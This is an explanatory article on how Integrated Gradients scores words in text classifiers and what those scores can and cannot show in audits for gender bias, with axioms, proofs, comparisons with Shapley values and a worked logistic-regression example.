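# Integrated Gradients in text classifiers: how words are scored, and how the scores are used to check for reliance on gender-related words

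## Text classifiers, gender-related words and the question an audit asks

Integrated Gradients (IG) divides a neural network's output among the parts of its input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on networks that handled images, text and molecules. In a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, the parts are words. Each word gets a positive or negative attribution score, which is its share of the output. Auditors use these scores to check whether a classifier that sorts CVs, biographies or online comments relies on words such as "she", "his" or "waitress".

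The best-known reason for checking is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that the company had trained its models on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and that the models marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon neutralised that term and some others, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't disadvantage women in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because the recommendations were close to random.

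### From a text to a probability

Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a classifier processes. In simple classifiers, each token is a word. Most recent models use a fixed vocabulary that keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into pieces. In an example from the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" is one token despite its length, while "bestest" is split into several. An unusual gender-related word may therefore be split into two or three tokens, each with its own score.

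A bag-of-words classifier takes account only of which words occur and how often. Word order makes no difference to it: "the nurse thanked the surgeon" and "the surgeon thanked the nurse" give the same output. The usual version is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain in full. During training on texts that already carry the right label, the algorithm learns one weight for every word in the vocabulary, positive if the word is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against. It also learns a constant, the bias term (nothing to do with bias in the social sense). To classify a text, the program multiplies each word's count $x_i$ by its weight $w_i$ and adds everything up:

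$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The sum $z$ is the logit, the raw score for the class. It can be any number, so the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5. In the textbook's example, a film review whose logit for "positive" is 0.833 has a 0.70 probability of being positive. With more than two classes, a common approach is to train a separate logistic regression for each class against all the rest.

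A transformer classifier first represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. BERT, the most widely used model of this family, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (twelve in BERT), as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes some information from all the other tokens, before and after, into each token's list. After the last layer, "she" has different numbers in every sentence where it occurs. A special marker at the front of the text goes through the same layers, and its final list of numbers represents the text as a whole. A small classifier on top turns that list into one logit per class, and the softmax, a function related to the sigmoid, turns the logits into probabilities that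 sum to 1.

An auditor can look up the weight of "she" in a bag-of-words classifier, but a transformer has no such weight. The effect of "she" on a transformer's output depends on the rest of the sentence, so the auditor needs a way to estimate that effect for each text.

### Gradients, baselines and signed scores

IG's estimate starts from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a bag-of-words classifier, the gradient of the logit with respect to a word's count is that word's weight, which is the same in every text. Sundararajan and colleagues treat gradients in a deep network as the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a linear model. But a deep network's gradient varies with the input, and it can be close to zero where the predicted probability is close to 1. If the probability of "surgeon"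 is already 0.999, a small change to any one word hardly moves it, so every word looks unimportant, including the ones that raised the probability.

These are the finished scores for an invented bag-of-words classifier that estimates whether a biography is a surgeon's. Each score is a share of the logit.

| She | operates | on | children |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

"Operates" strongly raises the score for "surgeon", and "she" lowers it. If the bias term is −0.5, the logit is 0.3 and the probability is 0.57.

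These scores are measured relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information". Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the baseline by the way people assign blame. When people hold a cause responsible for an outcome, they have in mind how things would have gone without it. For the toy classifier, the obvious baseline is an empty text, whose logit is just the bias term, −0.5. The four scores add up to 0.8, the difference between this logit and the actual input's logit of 0.3. IG has this property, called completeness, in general. It adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, including the region where the output was still changing.

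The usual baseline for images is a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero. They concede that no real sentence has all-zero embeddings, but they argue that unimportant words tend to have small embeddings after training, so zero can reasonably represent an unimportant word.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also shows why the scores are useful. It applies them to a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. The high scores were mostly on words a person would expect, such as "how many" for a numeric answer. But the name "charles" pushed the classifier towards "yes or no", which nobody had set out to look for. An audit for gender-related words checks scores in the same way, except that the auditor chooses the words beforehand.

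### Words that state gender and words that hint at it

The gender-related words that an audit checks can be explicit gender words, such as "she", "Mr", "mother" and "waitress", or proxy words, which don't state gender but are statistically associated with one gender. In the Wikipedia biographies behind *Wikigender* (2022), the words most predictive of a woman included "marriage", "model" and "dancer", and those most predictive of a man included "football", "officer" and "war". Amazon's CV-screening case became famous for the explicit gender word "women's", but according to Dastin, the models also favoured CVs with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on the CVs of male engineers.

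Researchers differ on which words they count as explicitly gendered and which as proxies, so two audits that both report on "gender words" may have scored different lists. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. They trained a second set after removing the person's first name, the forms of "he" and "she", and "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms", which they called explicit gender indicators. They kept all other words, so "husband", "mother" and "woman" appear in their results as candidate proxies. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also gives "mother" as its example of a proxy word. In contrast, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a study of image captions, includes "man", "woman", "lady", "boy" and "girl" in its list of explicit words. The definition above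 counts "mother" and "husband" as explicit because they state a gender, but it may not be the gender of the person the text describes. For example, a biography that mentions a "husband" is more often than not a woman's.

It is probably impossible to list every proxy for gender. After removing explicit gender indicators, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict the person's gender from the remaining text, using a sample balanced so that random guessing would be right half the time. A bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%. After plotting every word in the vocabulary by its correlation with gender, they concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

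### Three questions

An auditor who asks whether a classifier "relies on gender" could be asking whether the output changes when the gender word changes, how much of the output an attribution method credits to that word, or whether the decisions are unfair to a group. These questions are easy to confuse, and a classifier can pass a test for one while failing a test for another.

To find out whether the output changes, the auditor performs a counterfactual swap, replacing "she" with "he", leaving the rest of the text alone, and running the classifier again. If "he" has a weight of +0.4 in the invented surgeon classifier, the swap raises the logit from 0.3 to 1.5 and the probability from 0.57 to 0.82. In the real bag-of-words classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues, swapping changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies. They note that this shows what the classifier would have predicted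 if the same biography had used the other pronouns, but not what it would have predicted if the person had been of the other gender, since much else in the biography might then have been different too.

The attribution score for "she" in the toy example was −0.8, but swapping it for "he" moved the logit by 1.2, because the score compares "she" with no word and the swap compares it with "he". The two results can differ much more than this. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, trained a bag-of-words classifier on the same biographies and found that female and male words both had positive weights for physicians, with much larger weights for the female words. If the weights had been equal, a swap would not have changed the output, but "she" would still have had a positive score wherever it appeared in a physician's biography. Conversely,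 if "she" has a weight of zero and "he" does not, the score for "she" is zero but the swap still changes the output.

Judging whether a classifier's decisions are unfair to a group requires looking at many texts. One common measure is the gap in true positive rates, which for surgeons is the difference between the percentage of female surgeons the classifier correctly identifies as surgeons and the percentage of male surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their bag-of-words classifier identified 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have seen a field more male than the real one. Other measures include requiring the classifier to assign a class to both groups at the same rate, and the choice among measures is partly a moral one.

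Chen and colleagues tested how far this question is separate from the other two. They set the weights of all the words on their gender list to zero in their bag-of-words classifier. Swapping those words could then no longer change the output, so the gap under swapping was zero for every occupation. The attribution scores on those words must also be zero, since the score in such a classifier is weight times count. But the gap in true positive rates between actual men and actual women remained for most occupations. Chen and colleagues attribute this to bias through implicit gender features that their list missed. That likely explains much of the gap, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women within an occupation may also have different specialisms and so write about different work. The gap alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

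Transformers show a similar split. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured all three things separately in hate speech detectors. Swapping the gender words in a comment barely changed the predicted probability from their standard BERT classifier, by 0.66 percentage points on average. Yet the share of toxic comments the classifier missed differed by about 12 percentage points between comments that mention women and comments that mention men, a gap that an audit using only swaps would not have detected.

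A classifier can also use a gender word without producing a gap between groups, because the word can shift individual predictions in both directions and leave the group averages level. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network put attention weights above zero on the word "women" even for occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well. Attention weights are limited evidence, though, since Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a word can also influence a network by routes that bypass attention.

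Relying on a gender word is not always a fault. If the task is to identify whom a text is about, and a biography mentions a surgeon, her brother and her patients, the pronouns are the best evidence, and a low score on "her" would be worrying. Wang and colleagues similarly left comments with slurs out of their data, reasoning that a slur can reasonably count as direct evidence of toxicity. Occupation is a harder case. Physicians and surgeons write similar biographies, but far fewer of the surgeons are women, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that their classifiers may have used gender to tell the two apart. That is statistically sound enough, but their bag-of-words classifier labelled some women surgeons as physicians and recognised them as surgeons only after their pronouns were swapped.

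## What Integrated Gradients computes, and what has been proved for and against it

Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG for cases in which a word's gradient is close to zero even though the word matters. Their simplest example is a network with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its argument if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output of this network therefore equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the entire rise must be due to $x$ because it is the network's only input. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so multiplying it by the distance from the baseline, as one would multiply weight by count in a linear model, gives $x$ a score of zero.

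IG averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

### The formula and completeness

A text reaches the classifier as many numbers at once, either word counts or the coordinates of embeddings. Let $x$ be the list of those numbers, $x'$ the baseline, and $F$ the output that the auditor wants to explain, such as the logit for "surgeon". The IG score of the $i$-th number is

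$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every count or coordinate is halfway between its baseline value and its actual value. The partial derivative is the gradient at each point with respect to number $i$ alone. Because $\alpha$ covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of this gradient over the line. The factor in front is the distance that number $i$ travels. Multiplying the two gives a change in output, just as average speed times time gives a distance. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 runs of the network were enough.

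The factor in front also means that a number equal to its baseline value always scores zero. When the baseline is an empty text, a word that doesn't occur in a biography therefore scores zero. If a classifier treats the absence of "she" as evidence for "surgeon", that effect is already part of the baseline's output, and the word scores in a man's biography won't reflect it.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write $g(\alpha)$ for the output at fraction $\alpha$ of the way, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule,

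$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the IG scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1) - g(0)$. Hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The derivation only works if the gradients exist almost everywhere on the line. A network with ReLU components has kinks where the gradient jumps, but the line usually crosses them at isolated points, which don't affect an average. But *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the larger of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two inputs are equal at every point on the line, so the whole line lies on the kink and IG is undefined.

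Completeness is a good check on the software, but it only determines what the scores add up to. A method that gave the whole change in the model's output to the first word of every text would also be complete.

### The axioms

When a score looks wrong, the cause may be the method, the model, or the unnatural inputs used in the test. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated these causes, so they began with a list of axioms, or properties that an acceptable method should have.

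*Sensitivity* requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the two outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this requirement in the ReLU example. Every complete method satisfies it, because the one feature has to account for the whole difference in output. A companion axiom, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call *dummy*, requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function never depends. The method that credits the first word of every text violates this axiom.

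*Implementation invariance* means that two networks with the same output for every possible input must have the same scores, even if they are built differently. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it. Both work backwards through the layers using finite differences instead of gradients. The chain rule makes gradients independent of a network's internal layout, but it doesn't hold for finite differences. An auditor using one of these methods could therefore get different scores for "she" from two classifiers that give the same output for every text.

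*Linearity* requires that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, if a model averages the logits of two classifiers, the IG scores for the averaged logit are the averages of the two classifiers' scores.

*Symmetry* requires two features to get equal scores if swapping their values never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For example, if a classifier's output depends only on the total number of female pronouns, "she" and "her" must get the same score in a text that contains each word once.

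### Cost sharing and the uniqueness of IG

The formula predates deep learning and is known in economics as the Aumann-Shapley method of cost sharing, after a 1974 book by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. Suppose several towns share a waterworks whose cost depends on how much water each town demands, and all the demands grow proportionally from zero to their actual levels. Each town pays its demand multiplied by the cost of supplying it with one more unit, averaged over that growth. The payments add up to the total cost. IG with a baseline of zero is the same calculation, with words in place of towns and a logit in place of the cost.

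Proportional growth is only one route from the baseline to the input. A *path method* adds up gradients along some route, and some variants of IG for text use one that isn't straight. By the calculus above, all path methods are complete, but the individual scores depend on the route. An example is $F = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a toy model of a classifier that reacts only when two words occur together. If $x_1$ rises to 1 before $x_2$ starts to rise, $x_2$ gets all the credit, because the product stays at zero until then. The reverse order gives all the credit to $x_1$, and the straight line gives 0.5 to each.

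Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the natural choice of path. They relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman for the result that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. They also offered a proof that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

Neither claim holds as originally stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that the cost-sharing theorems apply to a different set of functions from those neural networks compute. Costs normally rise with demand, but a word can lower a logit. They repaired the result by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their actual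 values. Even then, the axioms don't single out methods that use one path, because an average over several paths also satisfies them.

The flaw in the symmetry argument had come to light a year earlier. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount, Lerma and Lucas noticed that the axiom applies only where two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and some other path everywhere else, and it will still satisfy symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by requiring that scores stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This forces the path to keep one shape for all inputs and baselines. They also prove three other characterisations of IG:

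| Methods under comparison | Properties that only IG combines |
|---|---|
| Path methods in which no feature ever moves backwards | Symmetry; no effect of a change of units |
| All methods that use a baseline | Linearity; completeness; non-decreasing positivity; no effect of a change of units; proportionality (if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each score is proportional to its input) |
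| All methods that use a baseline | Linearity; completeness; dummy; symmetric monotonicity (a feature to which the output is everywhere less responsive never gets a higher score per unit of change) |
| All methods that use a baseline | Credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents; scores that converge as polynomials approximate the function more and more closely |

The last two rows apply as they stand to smooth functions, and networks with ReLU components need further conditions.

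These results are sound, but an auditor still has to decide whether a question about gender words calls for the properties they establish for IG. The comparison with Shapley values shows that this choice can make a large difference. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. They also think it unlikely that any attribution method is best overall, since no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

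### Shapley values

Shapley values, the main alternative to IG, also come from cost sharing. The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's score is the change in output when that feature is switched, averaged over all the orders. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates these values.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with Shapley values on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line from baseline to input, the point at fraction $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ throughout, so IG scores them 1 and 0. Shapley values average over the two orders in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ can switch from their baseline values to their input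 values. If $x_1$ switches first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ switches, so $x_2$ gets the full change. In the other order, $x_1$ gets it. Each therefore scores 0.5.

They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But an auditor has a firmer basis for choosing, which is the question the audit is supposed to answer. Suppose $x_1$ counts the word "nurse", which occurs once in a biography, and $x_2$ counts "she", which occurs three times. IG gives "she" a score of zero. That is the right answer if the auditor wants to know what would happen with one "she" fewer, because the smaller count would still be 1. It is badly misleading about whether the classifier needs "she"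 at all, because deleting every "she" lowers the output from 1 to 0.

In other cases IG's division seems better. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the product $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 2. The Shapley method splits the output equally between the two inputs. IG gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output, because $x_1$ accounts for 100 of the 101 factors in the product.

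Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The words in a 20-word text can be added in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so software has to estimate the scores from a sample of them. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that some mixtures of input and baseline are so unlike the training data that they distort the scores. IG in a transformer may have the same problem, since no real text has embeddings halfway between zero and a word's embedding.

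### Two words that do the same job

A biography rarely mentions gender just once. Consider a classifier whose output goes up by 1 if it finds a female pronoun, but doesn't go up any further if it finds a second:

$$F = \min(1,\ \text{she} + \text{her})$$

Here "she" and "her" stand for the two words' counts. Take a text with one of each, and an empty text as the baseline. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the text, the counts sum to $2\alpha$, which reaches 1 at the halfway point. The gradient for each word is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so it averages 0.5. Each count changes by 1 from the baseline, so each word scores 0.5, and the scores add up to 1 as completeness requires.

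Deleting "she" leaves the output at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$. Deleting only "her" also leaves it at 1, and the output drops to 0 only when both words are deleted. The table shows this case next to the previous one.

| Function and input | Feature | IG | Shapley value | Fall in output if this feature alone goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| | $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
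| $\min(1, \text{she} + \text{her})$ at (1, 1) | she | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | her | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

So a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that removing the word will lower the output by 0.5. Occlusion does measure that drop, but it gives both pronouns a score of zero, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores gender. IG at least shows that the pronouns matter, though it doesn't show that either one is enough without the other.

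IG divides the score among the pronouns, so each pronoun scores less when there are more of them. With $n$ interchangeable pronouns, the output stops rising $1/n$ of the way from the baseline to the input, so each pronoun scores $1/n$. The largest single score is 0.1 in a biography with ten pronouns and 1 in a biography with one, although the pronouns together raise the classifier's output by the same amount in both.

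One remedy is to score groups of words. In the example, "she" and "her" together score 1, and the output also falls by 1 when both are removed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for this approach in general. It proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for group scores. In an audit, it is difficult to know which words belong in the group. If "waitress" or "sorority" can also trigger the response, a group of only pronouns will miss part of the credit.

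Retraining a classifier can change its IG scores even when its outputs on the training texts stay the same. Suppose "she" and "her" always occur together in those texts. A bag-of-words classifier with a weight of 1 on "she" and 0 on "her" then gives the same outputs on them as one with the weights reversed. IG describes both classifiers correctly, but an auditor who looks only at "she" finds heavy reliance in one and none in the other. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove more generally that when features are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of features. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. They recommend averaging scores across 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate.

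They also conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable whenever features are correlated. That conclusion is too broad for an audit that sums the scores of all its gender words, since the total in the example is 1 for both classifiers. Correlation is a real problem when credit moves between a word on the auditor's list and a proxy word that isn't on it. How much the scores vary also depends on the type of classifier. Logistic regression with the usual squared penalty on large weights has only one best set of weights, so retraining it on the same texts reproduces the same scores.

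A score can also describe the model accurately but mislead an auditor about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) lists IG among the methods that give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the class but help the model correct for something else. Suppose the word "family" is common in the biographies of family doctors, and also in women's biographies whatever their job. A classifier that identifies family doctors can then use "she" to discount "family" in women's biographies. "She" will have a negative score even if women make up half of the family doctors and half of everyone else. This classifier does rely on a gender word, and swapping the word would change its output, but an auditor would be wrong to infer that family doctors in the training data were mostly men.

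### The impossibility theorem

The examples so far use particular functions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about what a person can infer from attribution scores when the input changes.

The theorem treats the inference as a test between two hypotheses about the model, for example that a moderate increase in some feature raises the output or that it lowers the output. A person looks at the scores and uses some rule to choose between the hypotheses. The rule is judged by two probabilities: the chance that it is right when the first hypothesis is true, and the chance that it is right when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the scores can always make these probabilities add up to 1, either by tossing a coin (0.5 and 0.5) or by always choosing the first hypothesis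 (1 and 0). If the scores come from a complete and linear method, such as IG or SHAP, no rule can make the sum exceed 1.

The remaining assumptions are mild. The models under consideration must include functions that can bend a few times between the baseline and the input, a condition neural networks easily meet. The baseline also can't lie entirely within the range of changes that the question is about, because that would leave no room for the bends.

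One feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let $f(t) = t$, and let $g(t) = 3t$ up to $t = 0.5$ and $2 - t$ after that. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature scores 1 in both. If the feature increases to 1.2, $f$ rises to 1.2 but $g$ falls to 0.8, so no rule that uses only the score can predict the direction of change correctly for both functions. The scores of other features don't help, because in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each function can bend this way without affecting the other scores.

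The same trick can make IG fail to show whether a model is using a feature that it should ignore, which Bilodeau and colleagues treat as a separate task. If the output rises to 0.5 at the halfway point and falls back to 0 at the input, the feature scores zero, yet any small change to it alters the output. The opposite happens in the ReLU network at the start of this section, where $x$ scores 1 although the output is flat around $x = 2$. The plain gradient there is 0. Both values are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change at $x = 2$, while IG accounts for the output's rise from 0 to 1.

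A counterfactual swap, such as replacing "she" with "he", changes the input. In a transformer, the straight line from the baseline to the original input doesn't normally pass through the changed input, so IG doesn't evaluate the model there. Even if "she" has a strongly negative score, "he" could have a strongly negative, neutral or positive effect.

The theorem limits what people can infer from the scores of complete and linear methods, and IG is one such method. Some later papers overstate the theorem. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

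The theorem also requires features that can take more than a few values. The coordinates of an embedding meet this condition, although real texts only use the points that belong to tokens in the vocabulary. A feature that records only whether a word is present does not meet it, because there are no values between "absent" and "present" at which the model's output could change slope. In a model that adds up the effects of its words, the score for a word equals the effect of deleting it. The pronoun example shows that this equality does not hold once words interact, even with only two values per word.

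### Where the worst case may not apply

The theorem guarantees that any given way of reading the scores will fail for some model in the class, but a classifier trained on real biographies may not be that model. Linear models avoid this problem because the scores and the input together determine the weights of the words that occur. For infinitesimal changes to the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer by definition.

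Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out how much one has to know about a model before an explanation becomes useful. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. If the model is known to be linear, a single gradient is highly informative, because together with the prediction it determines the whole function. If the function can have wiggles too small to matter for any prediction, the gradient is uninformative, because a wiggle can give it almost any value. For smooth functions, a limit on steepness is not enough to make the gradient informative, but it becomes informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change, because the slope at one point then constrains the function nearby.

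Günther and colleagues prove that if one gradient explanation is uninformative for a class of functions, any finite number of them is also uninformative, because the function can have a separate small wiggle at each point. Their proofs concern the gradient at the input, whereas IG uses gradients along a whole line. A similar construction seems possible for IG, with the changes confined to a thin tube around the line.

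This standard of proof is strict because it covers only what an explanation excludes with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave it to future research to find out what many explanations together make probable. They also consider only tabular data and leave text for later. They think explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. A developer who uses IG to look for suspicious words is in this situation. Günther and colleagues are concerned with high-risk uses, where people need to rely on each conclusion, as a regulator would when certifying that a CV-screening tool ignores gender.

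Relying on IG in the second situation requires knowing that the classifier's gradients change slowly in the region that matters. Developers rarely have such a guarantee for a transformer. An auditor can check how much the gradients vary along the line from the baseline, since IG already computes gradients there, but this check doesn't cover the rest of the space. Researchers have studied empirically whether trained text classifiers behave well enough for IG to be reliable, using classifiers whose important words they know in advance.

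Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs, which can be more reliable than many elaborate attribution methods. To find out whether replacing "she" with "he" changes the prediction for a biography, an auditor needs one extra run of the classifier, while IG needs at least 20 and still may not give the answer. IG is more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know which words to change, because one calculation scores every word in the text, including those nobody would have thought to test.

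## A worked calculation in a bag-of-words classifier

For logistic regression on word counts, the IG integral has a short exact solution. A small example shows how "she" gets its score, and that some of the difficulties of a gender audit arise even in a classifier this simple.

### From weights to scores

Take a text with word counts $x_i$, a classifier with weights $w_i$ and bias term $b$, and an empty text as the baseline, so that every baseline count is zero. If the auditor wants to explain the logit, the gradient for word $i$ is $w_i$ at every point on the line. The average gradient is therefore also $w_i$, and multiplying it by the distance travelled gives

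$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{\text{logit}} = w_i x_i$$

This is weight times count. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that practitioners already inspect this product when they debug linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives the same product from a more general theory of attribution.

The probability takes one more step. Let $s = \sum_j w_j x_j$ be the sum of the products. At fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the empty text to the actual one, the logit is $b + \alpha s$. The gradient of the probability for word $i$ is then $w_i\,\sigma'(b + \alpha s)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\sigma'$ its slope. Integrating over $\alpha$ gives

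$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{\text{prob}} = w_i x_i \int_0^1 \sigma'(b + \alpha s)\,d\alpha = w_i x_i\,\frac{\sigma(b+s) - \sigma(b)}{s}$$

The fraction is the change in probability divided by the change in logit, which is the average slope of the sigmoid between the two texts. (If $s$ is zero, the fraction becomes $\sigma'(b)$.) The fraction is always positive and is the same for every word in a text, so explaining the probability instead of the logit changes neither the signs of the scores nor their order within the text. But it differs from one text to another.

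### The surgeon classifier

Suppose a classifier for surgeons' biographies has a bias term of −0.5 and weights of −0.8 for "she", +0.4 for "he", +1.5 for "operates" and +0.6 for "hospital". All other words have a weight of zero. The table gives the scores for "She operates at the hospital" and for the same sentence with "he" in place of "she".

| | Logit, "she" | Logit, "he" | Probability, "she" | Probability, "he" |
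|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.192 | +0.081 |
| operates | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.361 | +0.302 |
| hospital | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.144 | +0.121 |
| Sum of scores | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.312 | 0.503 |
| Output for the empty text | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Output for the actual text | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.690 | 0.881 |

(The sums in the last two columns come from unrounded scores.)

Replacing "she" with "he" raises the logit by 1.2. The scores of the two pronouns differ by the same amount, and the other words keep their scores.

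When scores are computed on the probability, the score for "operates" drops from 0.361 with "she" to 0.302 with "he", even though its weight and count are the same in both texts. The sigmoid is steepest at a logit of 0, where its slope is 0.25, and flattens on both sides. With "she", the logit runs from −0.5 to 0.8, close to the steepest part, and the average slope is 0.240. With "he", it runs from −0.5 to 2.0, and the average slope falls to 0.201. Every score is therefore 16% smaller than it would be with the average slope for "she".

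The difference between the pronoun scores also no longer equals the effect of the swap. The pronoun scores differ by 0.273, but the swap raises the probability by only 0.191, because the scores of "operates" and "hospital" fall by 0.059 and 0.023. An auditor who used the difference between the pronoun scores to measure the effect of the swap would overstate it by more than 40%.

The mismatch gets much worse when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a longer biography contains "she" and so many surgical terms that the products sum to 6. The logit is then 5.5 and the probability 0.996. "She" has a probability score of −0.082, but replacing it with "he" raises the probability by less than 0.003. The score is larger because it includes the part of the line where the probability is near 0.5 and changes fastest. The swap again raises the logit by 1.2.

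### Choosing the logit or the probability

These figures support using the logit to compare texts, since it always gives a word with a fixed weight and count the same score. For a related reason, SHAP's documentation page *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* converts a text classifier's probabilities to logits, because probabilities aren't additive. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integration-based methods, which include IG, did better when they explained logits. That benchmark used image models, so it is only weak evidence about text.

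The best case for scoring words by their effect on the probability rather than the logit comes from Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* In a classifier with one logit per class, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adding 2 to the weight of "she" for every occupation therefore doesn't change the classifier's predictions, but it raises the logit score of each "she" by 2. Implementation invariance is meant to prevent this kind of discrepancy. Lerma and Lucas also note that training compares the probabilities, not the logits, with the correct answers. They consider vanishing gradients, the usual objection to using probabilities, much less of a problem for IG.

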